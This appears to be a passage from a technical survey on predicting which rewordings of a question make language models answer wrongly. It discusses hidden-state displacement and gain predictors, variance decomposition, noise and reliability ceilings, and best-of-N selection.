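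A more direct experiment replaced the hidden state of one prompt with that of its rewrite partway through the model, then ran the remaining layers. On Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer normally differed by 2.49 between the two prompts, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way through to 0.73. Differences in hidden states therefore affect the probability of the correct answer. But making the states equal removes any difference in direction as well as the distance between them, so the experiment can't show that distance is what matters.

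### Why distance can't separate help from harm

The limit applies to the size of the change and ignores its sign. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (2, 0). Three rewrites shift the state by the same distance in different directions:

| Shift in the hidden state | Distance | Limit on the change | Predicted change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 6 | +6 |
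| (−3, 0) | 3 | 6 | −6 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 6 | 0 |

All three rewrites shift the hidden state by the same distance, but the first makes the correct answer much more likely, the second makes it much less likely, and the third has no effect. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so they can shift in far more ways that barely affect the answer. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the gradient, so a random shift would change the log probability by less than 2% of the limit.

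Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, studied three ways of optimising prompts for Gemma 2 2B to label online comments. As a control, they added useless padding of the same length. The optimised prompts and the padding both shifted the hidden states substantially, but the optimised prompts improved performance and the padding made it worse.

Restoring the sign doesn't help if the measurement is taken at too early a layer. Hu and colleagues used the dot product itself, halfway through Qwen3-32B, to predict whether a rewrite would eliminate the correct option's lead over the other options, and got an AUROC of 0.683. Ignoring the rewrite and using only the size of the lead in the original wording gave 0.869. The distance between the states at that depth was no better than chance by itself, with an AUROC of 0.462. They then looked at what happens to the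 difference in later layers.

### Clean margin, displacement and gain

The predictor that Hu and colleagues settled on uses three numbers:

- **Clean margin (*M*)** is the correct option's lead over the highest-scoring wrong option in the original wording. The scores are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.
- **Displacement (*D*)** is the distance between the hidden states of the original and the rewrite, at the last token of each prompt.
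- **Gain (*G*)** is the displacement at a slightly later layer divided by *D*. A gain above 1 means that the states are moving apart, and a gain below 1 means that they are converging.

For Qwen3-32B, *D* comes from layer 52 of 64 and the later layer is 54. For Gemma 4 31B, the two layers are 38 and 45 of 60.

Suppose the original wording gives scores of 12, 9, 7 and 4 to options A to D, and A is correct. The clean margin is 12 − 9 = 3. Now suppose the hidden states have only two numbers:

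| Layer | Original | Rewrite | Difference | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | (10, 4) | (15, 4) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| 54 | (12, 6) | (18, 14) | (6, 8) | 10 |

Here *D* is 5 and *G* is 10/5 = 2. A logistic regression combines the three quantities, after putting them on a common scale, into a probability of failure:

risk = σ(b₀ + b₁M + b₂D + b₃G)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the fitted formula, risk is higher when the margin is small and when the displacement and gain are large.

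### Predicting which rewrites fail

Hu and colleagues took 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each with six published rewrites. Some rewrites rearrange the grammar, and others add material such as a red herring. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as originally worded, and counted a rewrite as a failure if it led to a wrong answer. They then trained the predictor on five kinds of rewrite and tested it on the sixth, using questions that weren't in the training data.

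| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 399 | 428 |
| Rewrites | 2,394 | 2,568 |
| Failures | 193 (8.1%) | 185 (7.2%) |
| AUROC, clean margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC, all three quantities | 0.953 | 0.910 |

Clean margin can't rank the rewrites of one question, so its AUROC comes entirely from telling fragile questions from robust ones. One wording of a question is often enough to make that distinction. Mishra and colleagues could identify sensitive physics problems almost as well from a single version (AUROC 0.747) as from all four. Displacement and gain differ for each rewrite, so they can also help rank the rewrites of one question.

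To test this, Hu and colleagues used the 92 questions for which Qwen answered some rewrites correctly and others incorrectly. These gave 625 pairs, each with one successful and one failed rewrite of the same question. The failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68.0% of pairs and the larger gain in 77.8%. When the two measures were scaled equally and added, the failed rewrite had the larger sum in 81.4% of pairs.

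Some of this could come from recognising the type of rewrite. Qwen failed on 11.8% of one type and 5.0% of another, and a predictor that used only the type got 62.1% of pairs right. But the links with displacement and gain remained strong after the researchers accounted for type. In a regression that compared only rewrites of the same question, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the gain multiplied the odds of failure by 5.5, and the figure for displacement was 2.5.

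The 81.4% is the strongest result so far for ranking wordings of a single question from hidden states. The 2024 probe by Cao and colleagues stayed close to 50%. However, the 625 pairs come from only 92 questions, so the 81.4% could easily be off by several points. It also depends on layers that the researchers chose using the same questions.

### What the three numbers leave out

Displacement and gain are both based on distance, so, like the bound, they ignore the direction of the difference. In the numerical example, the difference at layer 54 was (6, 8). A difference of (6, −8) would have given the same displacement and gain. Suppose the correct option's lead changes by half of the second number. The first rewrite would raise the lead from 3 to 7, while the second would lower it to −1 and produce a wrong answer, but the predictor would give both the same risk.

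Hu and colleagues tested whether this matters in Qwen by editing hidden states at layer 54. They split the difference between a rewrite and its original into a part that continues in the direction it had at layer 52, like the 6 in the example, and a sideways part, like the 8. Then they gave a failed rewrite the sideways direction of a successful rewrite of the same question, without changing its displacement or gain. This corrected 75% of the failures (33 of 44), while turning the state by the same angle in a random direction corrected about 39%. The reverse swap made 34% of successful rewrites fail, compared with about 1% for random turns.

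The experiment used only the 44 questions for which the edit was numerically feasible in both directions, so the percentages may not hold for all failures. It still shows that two rewrites can have the same displacement and gain but different answers. The predictor works because large late changes are often harmful when the original answer was right, but it can't detect which ones are.

*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, suggests what such a direction might represent. It examined 158 cases in which rewording a question about a chest X-ray changed MedGemma 4B's yes-or-no answer. It used a tool that splits hidden states into separate features and compared the features for the two wordings at layer 17. One feature was active for formal clinical language and inactive for casual phrasing. In one question about fluid around the lungs, it was almost inactive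 for the original and strongly active for the paraphrase. But because the answer changed in every case, the study can't show how often the same feature switches on without affecting the answer.

### Searching for risky rewrites

A predictor can look good on a fixed set of rewrites because its designers adjusted it to that set. Hu and colleagues therefore froze the formula and used it to search for new rewrites that Qwen would get wrong. The search covered 241 MMLU questions that they hadn't used before and that Qwen answered correctly in the original wording. It worked as follows:

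1. A language model wrote natural rewrites of each question, and an automatic check rejected those that changed the task or hinted at the answer.
2. The predictor scored the rewrites, and the search kept the four riskiest for each question. It also set aside two low-risk rewrites as controls.
3. The language model wrote up to six variations of each risky rewrite, and the search again kept the four riskiest. It repeated this step twice more.
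4. Only then did the researchers look at Qwen's answers to the rewrites.

The search scored 25,691 rewrites. Qwen failed on 20.02% of the final high-risk rewrites and 2.49% of the low-risk controls, an eightfold difference. Every question contributed four high-risk rewrites and two controls, so the gap can't come from harder questions in the high-risk group.

The gap in failure rates could partly come from changes in meaning, because the final rewrites went through three more rounds of rewording than the controls. A fairer comparison uses the high-risk rewrites from the first round, which came from the same batch as the controls. Qwen failed on 12.55% of those, which is still five times the rate for the controls.

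The predictor had an AUROC of 0.905 across all the rewrites whose answers the researchers checked, compared with 0.797 for displacement alone, 0.776 for gain alone and 0.740 for clean margin alone. The change in prompt length had an AUROC of 0.535, barely better than chance. Qwen failed 0.36% of the time when the predicted risk was below 5% and 57.4% of the time when it was 75% or more.

Hu and colleagues sorted the rewrites into 12 groups by how the wording had changed, before looking at any answers, but found no rule for identifying bad wording in other questions. Some groups depended on the content of particular questions, while others mixed synonyms, changes of voice and general restructuring. The harmful wordings may have little in common on the surface, which would help explain why length and other text features are poor predictors. The rewriting model or the grouping method could also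 have missed a pattern.

Even in the final high-risk group, Qwen answered about 80% correctly. The predictor is therefore better suited to finding test cases for developers than to warning users that a particular wording will fail.

### Transfer to ReClor

The predictor did less well on ReClor, a set of reading questions that require logical reasoning. Hu and colleagues wrote rewrites for 250 of these questions, including paraphrases with different words, paraphrases with different grammar, and versions with irrelevant information added. They applied, without changes, the formula they had fitted on MMLU.

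Qwen answered 214 of the questions correctly in their original wording and failed on 15 of the 604 rewrites of those questions, or 2.5%. The predictor's AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.956 for clean margin alone, so adding information about the rewrite made the ranking worse. The predictor also overestimated the risk of failure, predicting 10.0% on average, four times the actual rate.

Replacing the gain with the displacement at layer 54 raised the AUROC to 0.978. Both versions contain the same information, because the later displacement is the earlier one multiplied by the gain. But a logistic regression adds its inputs together, so its predictions depend on which of the two numbers it receives. Hu and colleagues devised this version after seeing the first ReClor result, so the Qwen result is less convincing as a test. They fixed both versions before testing Gemma, where the original had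 an AUROC of 0.934 and the new one 0.969, but Gemma had only 14 failures.

With so few failures, a handful of rewrites could change the ranking of these methods. The overstated risk is a more reliable finding and matters more in practice. Anyone rewording prompts whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold would need to reset that threshold for each new kind of question, using a set of scored examples.

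### Did the rewrites keep the meaning?

Some of the MMLU rewrites may have failed because they asked for something different from the original questions. Hu and colleagues had an AI system check, by a strict standard, whether all six rewrites of 100 questions preserved the task. It accepted every example of two types and 61 of the 100 red herrings, but rejected every example of the other three types. Those three types all rearrange or combine sentences, and they include the two with the highest failure rates.

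The predictor worked about as well on the accepted rewrites as on the rejected ones, with AUROCs of 0.953 and 0.961. This suggests that it doesn't rely only on changes in meaning. But the accepted set contained just 19 failures, and the questions overlapped with the data used to fit the predictor. Hu and colleagues also describe the AI's judgements as preliminary, partly because the checking process had filled in some labels by default. A person would need to check the rewrites to settle the matter.

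### Failures that depend on the order of the answers

A phrasing may be bad for only one order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues tested this on rewrites of a new set of ReClor questions. They gave Qwen each question with its four options in four orders, moving the first option to the end each time. They kept only the questions that Qwen answered correctly in the original wording under all four orders, which left 538 rewrites of 189 questions.

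Of these rewrites, 32 failed in at least one of the four orders of the answer options. Of those 32, 28 failed in only one order, three in two, one in three, and none in all four. Reordering the options would usually have produced the right answer from the same "bad" wording.

Four rewrites failed in two or more orders. With 37 failures in 2,152 trials, only about one would have done so if every trial had the same independent chance of failing, so some wordings or questions seem to be more fragile than others. But for most rewrites that failed, the combination of wording and order caused the failure, so a warning calculated for one order may not apply to another.

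This also limits any attempt to learn a general direction for bad wording. In a related experiment, the researchers corrected 16 of 37 failures by editing the output of one component in layer 54, using the difference between the original and the rewrite under the current order. Equally large edits taken from other questions whose answer had the same letter corrected only 10 of 148, and random edits corrected none.

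### What the predictor needs

The most obvious requirement is a reference phrasing. Someone with two wordings of a question can calculate the distance between their hidden states, but that distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which wording is better. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording, so a rewrite can only match the original or do worse.

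This leaves out the cases where rewording would help. Qwen got 101 of the 500 MMLU questions wrong in the original wording. For those questions, a rewrite that moves the hidden state a long way might produce the right answer, but the predictor would still rate it as risky. Its score is better understood as a prediction that the answer will change, which amounts to predicting failure only when the original answer was right.

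Needing an answer key is a related problem. If the model's original answer is correct, the clean margin equals the gap between its two highest-scoring options, which anyone with access to the scores can calculate without a key. But without the key, they don't know whether the original answer is correct, so they can't tell whether a likely change of answer is good or bad.

The predictor also requires the right layers. Hu and colleagues chose layers 52 and 54 for Qwen after seeing which ones predicted failures best on the MMLU data. Holding out questions when fitting the formula doesn't correct for this choice. The table shows the AUROC when the later of the two measurements comes from different layers:

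| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.869 | 0.877 | 0.906 | 0.923 | 0.953 | 0.916 |

The peak may be slightly too high because it is the best of several results, but the neighbouring layers also do better than clean margin alone. The best layers also vary between models, which is a more practical concern. A formula fitted on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.900 on Gemma with Gemma's own best layers, but 0.811 with layers at the same relative depth as Qwen's. Finding the best layers for a new model requires a collection of known failures.

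### A late warning

The table also shows that the useful information appears late. At layer 40, more than 60% of the way through the network, the predictor was no better than clean margin alone. By layer 54, Qwen has only ten layers left to run. In a multiple-choice test the model's next token is its answer, so finishing the forward pass would show which option it picks, with little extra computation. No prediction is needed, because the original answer is known to be right and any different choice is a failure.

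When Hu and colleagues replaced a failed rewrite's final hidden state at layer 54 with that of the original question, Qwen gave the right answer in 80.7% of 187 cases. Moving the state only halfway towards the original corrected 51.3%. Most of the difference between success and failure was therefore already in this one vector by layer 54, although the remaining failures show that other token positions also affect the answer.

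The researchers built their most accurate predictor on ReClor by adding the dot product between the gradient and the difference in hidden states at layer 54, which restores the sign that the bound discards. The AUROC rose from 0.974 to 1.000, with 14 failures. But this predictor uses the correct answer to define the gradient, and it is measured when the model has almost chosen an option, so it too is better suited to studying why a rewrite fails than to giving a warning.

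It may be possible to predict failure from earlier layers. In an exploratory analysis, Hu and colleagues used measurements from those layers to estimate how much the difference would grow in later ones. Predicting failure from that estimate gave an AUROC of 0.922, but they used the same MMLU data and were still developing the method.

The timing would matter much less for long answers, because a warning at layer 54 would still save nearly all of the computation. But Hu and colleagues tested the predictor only on one-letter answers, with Qwen's reasoning mode turned off. Their results don't show whether a difference at the end of the prompt can predict the quality of a long response.

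### Why the 2024 probe could have failed where this succeeded

That separate question is close to the one Cao and colleagues asked. Their probe had to predict which phrasing would lead to a better free-form response, such as an exercise plan. The quality of a plan depends on a judge's opinion and on hundreds of tokens the model hasn't written yet, while a letter answer depends only on the next token. Even if both sets of hidden states contained equally good information about wording, it would be much harder to detect for plans than for letter answers.

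Cao and colleagues' pairs were also harder to order. They used every pair of phrasings, including those with almost the same score, whose order may have been mostly noise. Hu and colleagues only compared rewrites that led to a right answer with rewrites that led to a wrong one.

The 2024 probe also had no reference phrasing. Fu and Barez used the original query as a reference, on the same 100 queries and with free-form responses. For each query, they found the paraphrase on which Llama-2-13B-chat did worst, according to a separate model that scores responses, and measured the distance between the hidden states of the paraphrase and the original at layer 20 of 40. Performance tended to drop more when the distance was larger, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36.

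This suggests that a reference helps even with long answers, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The correlation compares the worst paraphrases of different queries, so it may show only that some queries have both larger distances and larger drops. Fu and Barez also found that the worst paraphrase was farther from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. But the original might be unusually far from all of its paraphrases, since GPT-4 wrote them and a person wrote the original. It would be better to compare the original's distance to the worst paraphrase with its distance to the other nine.

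Comparing a rewrite with the original question helps most when the original is known to work well. In the study by Hu and colleagues, moving away from the original could only do harm. But many paraphrases in RobustAlpacaEval did better than the original, and a measure based on distance from the original would flag these as risky too.

The 2024 probe was also harder to train because it had thousands of inputs and little training data, while the later predictor had to fit weights for just three quantities. If the direction of a harmful change varies from question to question, a probe trained on some questions may learn little that applies to others, but distance can still be useful because it doesn't depend on direction. The editing experiments by Hu and colleagues support this, since edits taken from other questions seldom worked. Aleksandrov and colleagues found something similar with optimised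 prompts. Adding the average shift in hidden states to every input had about the same effect as a random shift, but adding the shift calculated for that particular input reproduced most of the change in the model's next-token probabilities.

The models also differ, as Llama-2-7B-chat is older and much smaller than Qwen3-32B. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Applying displacement and gain to the eleven phrasings in RobustAlpacaEval would help separate them, because it would add the reference while keeping the long answers and imperfect originals. If pairwise accuracy fell back to about 50%, the success on MMLU would probably be due to its one-letter answers and known-good originals.

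## What a useful predictor would need to capture

Most of the successful predictors solved an easier problem than finding the worst wording of one request. The table shows what each predictor had to distinguish, what information it used, and how its result compares with an alternative.

| Study | What it had to tell apart | Information used | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and colleagues | Instructions for a task, averaged over 1,000 inputs | Perplexity | 58.2% accuracy (OPT 175B) | 56.4% for handwritten instructions |
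| Yang and colleagues | Instructions for a task | The model's answers to a batch of inputs | Macro F1 of 0.597 | 0.680 for the best instruction |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | MATH problems that a model solves or fails | Hidden state | AUROC of 0.855 | 0.783 from the words alone |
| Razavi and colleagues | Right and wrong answers, with all TriviaQA questions and phrasings pooled | Prompt text | 65% accuracy | 55% for always predicting failure |
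| Sun and colleagues | Different instructions for one maths problem | Text of the problem and instruction | 8.8% better | Best fixed instruction |
| Hongyuan Lu and colleagues | Commonest and rarest wordings of one maths problem | Word frequency | 71.5% solved (DeepSeek-V3) | 63.6% with the rarest wording |
| Hu and colleagues | Successful and failed rewrites of one question | Hidden states of the rewrite and the original | 81.4% of pairs | 62.1% from the type of rewrite |
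| Cao and colleagues | Any two phrasings of one query | Llama-2-70B-chat's own preference | 53.0% of pairs | 50% by chance |

Only the last four studies compare prompts for the same question. Sun and colleagues' instructions differed in what they told the model to do, Hongyuan Lu and colleagues compared two extremes, and Hu and colleagues started from wordings they knew worked. Cao and colleagues had none of these advantages, and their best result is barely above chance.

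### Splitting a score into parts

A score can be split in the way statisticians do in an analysis of variance:

score = overall average + question effect + wording effect + interaction + noise

The question effect is how much easier or harder the question is than average. The wording effect is how much better or worse the wording does than the average wording across all questions. The interaction is the effect specific to that question in that wording, and the noise is the variation between runs of the same prompt.

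This worked example, which isn't from any of the studies, uses the earlier invented percentages for three questions in three wordings. The overall average is 53.3. The hard question averages 20, so its effect is −33.3. Wording 2 averages 58, so its effect is +4.7. Adding both effects to the overall average gives an expected score of 24.7 for the hard question in wording 2, but the actual score is 9. The interaction is the difference, −15.7, which is large enough to make wording 2 the worst for this question even though it is the best on average.

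Across all nine scores, the question effect accounts for 89% of the variance, the wording effect for 1.5% and the interaction for 9.4%. Among wordings of the same question, where difficulty is constant, the interaction makes up 87% of the remaining variance.

For real requests, even the wording effect mostly disappears. The fourth paraphrase of a request for an exercise plan shares nothing with the fourth paraphrase of a question about spam, except perhaps a general feature such as a typo. Unless such a feature hurts most requests, the worst phrasing of a request depends on the interaction between the wording and that request.

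Each family of signals can capture only some of these parts. Report cards and the clean margin measure the question effect, and probes trained on one wording per problem mostly do too. Average perplexity, mutual information and global entropy describe a wording over many inputs, so they can capture the wording effect but not the interaction. A signal can capture the interaction only if its value depends on the particular question and wording together, as do the perplexity of a single phrasing, its hidden state and its displacement from a reference. But this isn't sufficient, since among wordings of the same query, higher perplexity was about as likely to accompany a higher score as a lower one.

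### How large is the interaction?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how different kinds of change affect accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful word-level change, such as adding typos, lowered the eight models' average accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Paraphrasing lowered it by 1.2 points or less for seven of them, and by 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos therefore have a real wording effect, which a spelling checker could predict. Paraphrasing has little average effect on most models, so if it matters much for individual questions, it must help some and hurt others.

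Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences within them. The within-question part was about half for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They describe this figure as an upper limit because it includes the effects of typos and formatting changes as well as paraphrases, and because they ran each prompt only once. For example, a model that got every question right 80% of the time, however it was worded, would have nearly all its variance within questions even though wording made no difference.

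Repeated runs can separate the effect of prompts from noise. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 system prompts (general instructions placed before the user's question) on Qwen3-4B, sampling 128 answers for each combination of system prompt and question. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, results varied much more between system prompts than between repeated answers. On problems from the AIME maths competition, the noise was larger than the differences between system prompts.

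The differences between system prompts on AIME also shrank as Gao and colleagues averaged over more problems, because a system prompt that helped with one problem could hurt with another. Searching for a better system prompt using all 30 problems produced no improvement, but using only two problems on which the system prompts performed very differently produced a system prompt that also worked on other reasoning tests.

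A simple formula shows how averaging hides an interaction. If *W* is the variance of the wording effect and *I* the variance of the interaction, the true averages over *K* questions have a variance of

W + I / K

If the wording effect has a standard deviation of 1 point and the interaction between wording and question has a standard deviation of 10, then scores on a single question vary across wordings with a standard deviation of about 10 points. This falls to 2.1 points when scores are averaged over 30 questions, and to 1.05 over 1,000.

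In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) fitted a model with these parts, plus terms for temperature and the choice of language model. On 200 MMLU questions with four prompts, differences between questions explained about 80% of the uncertainty in average accuracy, and terms involving the prompt explained only 2.7%. But calculating the uncertainty in an average involves dividing the variance between questions by 200 and the variance from the interaction between question and prompt by 800. An interaction with a tenth of the variance between questions would therefore contribute only a fortieth as much to that uncertainty.

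The share of variance that prompts explain also depends on what the score measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' output but only 4% of the variance in its quantity. Repeated sampling from the same model explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in quantity.

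A useful predictor would need to account for which model will run the prompt, because the effect of wording can depend on the model as well as the question. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested models that grade text and found that prompting strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while its interaction with the grading model explained 5.6%.

### Repeatability sets a ceiling

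No predictor can forecast the noise in a score. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and it equals the expected correlation between two independent runs. Even a predictor that matched every true value exactly would correlate with the scores from one run at only

highest possible correlation = √reliability

If two runs correlate at 0.5, the ceiling is √0.5, or 0.71. This is a standard result in the theory of testing, though none of the prompt-prediction studies in the table applies it. Averaging over more runs raises the ceiling. With *k* runs that correlate with one another at *r*, the reliability of their average is

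k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For eight runs that correlate at 0.5, this gives 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.94.

The relevant reliability is that of score differences between phrasings of the same question, which is probably lower than that of differences between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a language model scored answers repeatedly, and 55.3% of the variance was between questions and 44.7% was noise. The ceiling for predicting differences between questions is therefore 0.74. If phrasings of one question had a quarter as much real variance and the same noise, their reliability would be 0.24 and the ceiling 0.49. Cao and colleagues scored each phrasing only once, so the ceiling for their benchmark is unknown.

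*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates real differences between questions from sampling noise by drawing several answers to each question. The same method would work for different phrasings of the same question.

### Where the noise comes from

Some apparent effects of wording come from software that scores answers incorrectly. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the researchers scored the open models by which answer option had the highest probability. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let the model write an answer and had another model compare it with the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

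Messing found a similar problem with a fifth MMLU prompt, which had no instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off. He excluded this prompt, but counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the uncertainty from 2.7% to 70%. A predictor trained on such scores could do very well just by detecting a missing format instruction.

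Better scoring didn't remove every difference between templates. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets. For 73% of the questions, the answers from all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, some templates produced a right answer and others a wrong one, even though average accuracy hardly changed. The share of questions with the same verdict across templates was 88% on SimpleQA but only 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These failures could come from an interaction between template and question, or from chance variation between runs.

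Results can vary substantially by chance even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a coding model under identical conditions, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. Someone who had used a different wording for each run might have attributed all of these changes to the wording.

If a model grades the answers, its judgements add noise too. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), though, generating new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging the same answers again. For a study with that ratio, extra answers would be more useful than extra judgements of the same answer.

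Repeating a judgement with the same instructions doesn't reveal errors caused by those instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Identical runs had a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature near 0. Rewording the judge's instructions lowered it to about 0.40 on average, similar to the 0.39 for identical instructions at a temperature of 0.7. The phrasing rated worst under one judge prompt may therefore be rated acceptable under another, and agreement between two runs with the same judge prompt would overstate how reliable the ranking is.

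Some effects of wording are much larger than noise. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge from images how far a task has progressed. It ran each of 300 combinations of images and instruction ten times. The average standard deviation was 0.09 across identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases. Squaring these figures suggests that only about 3% of the variance across paraphrases was noise, which leaves plenty of real variation to predict.

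### A small spread in benchmark averages

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) tests a reasoning model with prompts that vary in wording, level of detail, answer format and where the problem appears. For each prompt, NVIDIA averaged accuracy over eight runs with different random seeds, then took the standard deviation of those averages:

| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
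| GPQA | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition maths | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

Nemotron's spread is below one point on all four benchmarks, so the choice among these prompts matters little when comparing benchmark scores. It could still matter a great deal for a single question. If changing the prompt typically raised or lowered the success rate on each of a benchmark's 200 questions by 10 points, in directions that varied from question to question, the averages would differ by only about 10/√200, or 0.7 points.

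Sampling noise can produce a similar spread. If the model always gives the same answer to half of the 200 questions and gets each of the others right 80% of the time, accuracy averaged over eight runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points even if wording has no effect. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but success rates for each question and prompt could be.

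### Finding the worst of eleven

A weak correlation is of little use for finding an extreme. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 11 is on average 1.586 standard deviations below the mean. If the predictions are also normal, the phrasing that a predictor ranks last has an expected score of

mean − 1.586 × correlation × standard deviation

Cao and colleagues report the figures needed for this calculation, though they don't make it themselves. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the mean was 29.18 and the average standard deviation within a query was 15.61.

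| Correlation with the score | Expected score of the phrasing ranked last | Expected score of the phrasing ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 0.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 41.6 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 53.9 |

The worst phrasings actually averaged 9.38, above the normal approximation's estimate of 4.4, because scores can't fall below zero and so aren't quite normally distributed. The approximation is closer for the best phrasings, which averaged 54.86.

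Pairwise accuracy can be put on the same scale. For two jointly normal quantities,

correlation = sin( π × (pairwise accuracy − 0.5) )

Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy of 53.02% in choosing between phrasings corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between predicted and actual scores. The phrasing that such a predictor flagged as worst would score about 2.3 points below average, while the true worst is almost 20 points below. It would identify the true worst about 12% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. Even a predictor with a correlation of 0.5 would identify it only a little more than a quarter of the time.

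The 81.4% that Hu and colleagues report can't be converted this way, because their pairs always contain one success and one failure, while the formula assumes pairs drawn at random from a continuous range of scores.

Which phrasing scores worst in a run depends partly on luck. If two runs correlate at 0.5, the phrasing that scored worst in one run would average 16.8 in the next, well above its original score.

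The table also suggests that a predictor is more useful for choosing a good phrasing than for avoiding the worst one. With a correlation of 0.5, picking the top-ranked phrasing gives an expected score of 41.6, compared with 30.4 for rejecting the bottom-ranked one and picking at random from the other ten.

### Telling help from harm

Displacement and gain predict that an answer will change, but not whether the change will improve it. If answers improve and worsen equally often and by equal amounts, even a perfect measure of the size of the change has no correlation with its direction.

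A predicted change of answer is a better sign of failure when the original answer was likely to be right. As a rough calculation, suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and rewriting the prompt makes the model switch to one of the other three at random. If the original answer was right with probability *a*, the switch does harm with probability *a* and helps with probability (1 − *a*)/3. At *a* = 0.8, harm is 12 times as likely as help, so predicting a change is nearly as good as predicting a failure. At *a* = 0.25, harm and help are equally likely. The model is probably right less often on questions where its answer changes easily, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to *a*.

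In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues gave the model cues that pointed to a particular answer and tried to predict the direction of the effect. They kept the model's written reasoning fixed and used gradients to predict whether part of the resulting change in the hidden states would make that answer more or less likely. The prediction was right in 73 of 82 cases, but they devised this analysis after a planned test had failed. The method also requires choosing an answer to measure, so it can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones without the answer key.

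### Beating a few trial runs

Someone who can score answers can try several phrasings and keep the best response, so they don't need a predictor. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the better of two phrasings averaged 37.34 and the best of three averaged 41.97. By the formula above, a predictor that chooses among 11 phrasings would need a correlation of 0.33 to do as well as trying two, and 0.52 to do as well as trying three. Choosing by the model's own preferences, which have a correlation of 0.09, would average about 31.5.

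These figures slightly understate how well the predictor does, because they treat the judge's score as the response's true quality. A person who keeps a response benefits if it happens to be good, but not if the judge merely overrated it.

Without an answer key, a person would need a model to judge the responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 requests with four responses each. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same request. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the comparisons were ties.

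On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly achieved 61% of the possible improvement, while scoring them separately achieved 21%, although 500 easy pairs raised both figures. If a judge did equally well on Llama-2-70B-chat's responses, trying two phrasings and keeping the response it preferred would give an average score of about 34.2. A predictor choosing among 11 phrasings would need a correlation of 0.20 to match that, about twice the correlation that the model's own preferences achieved.
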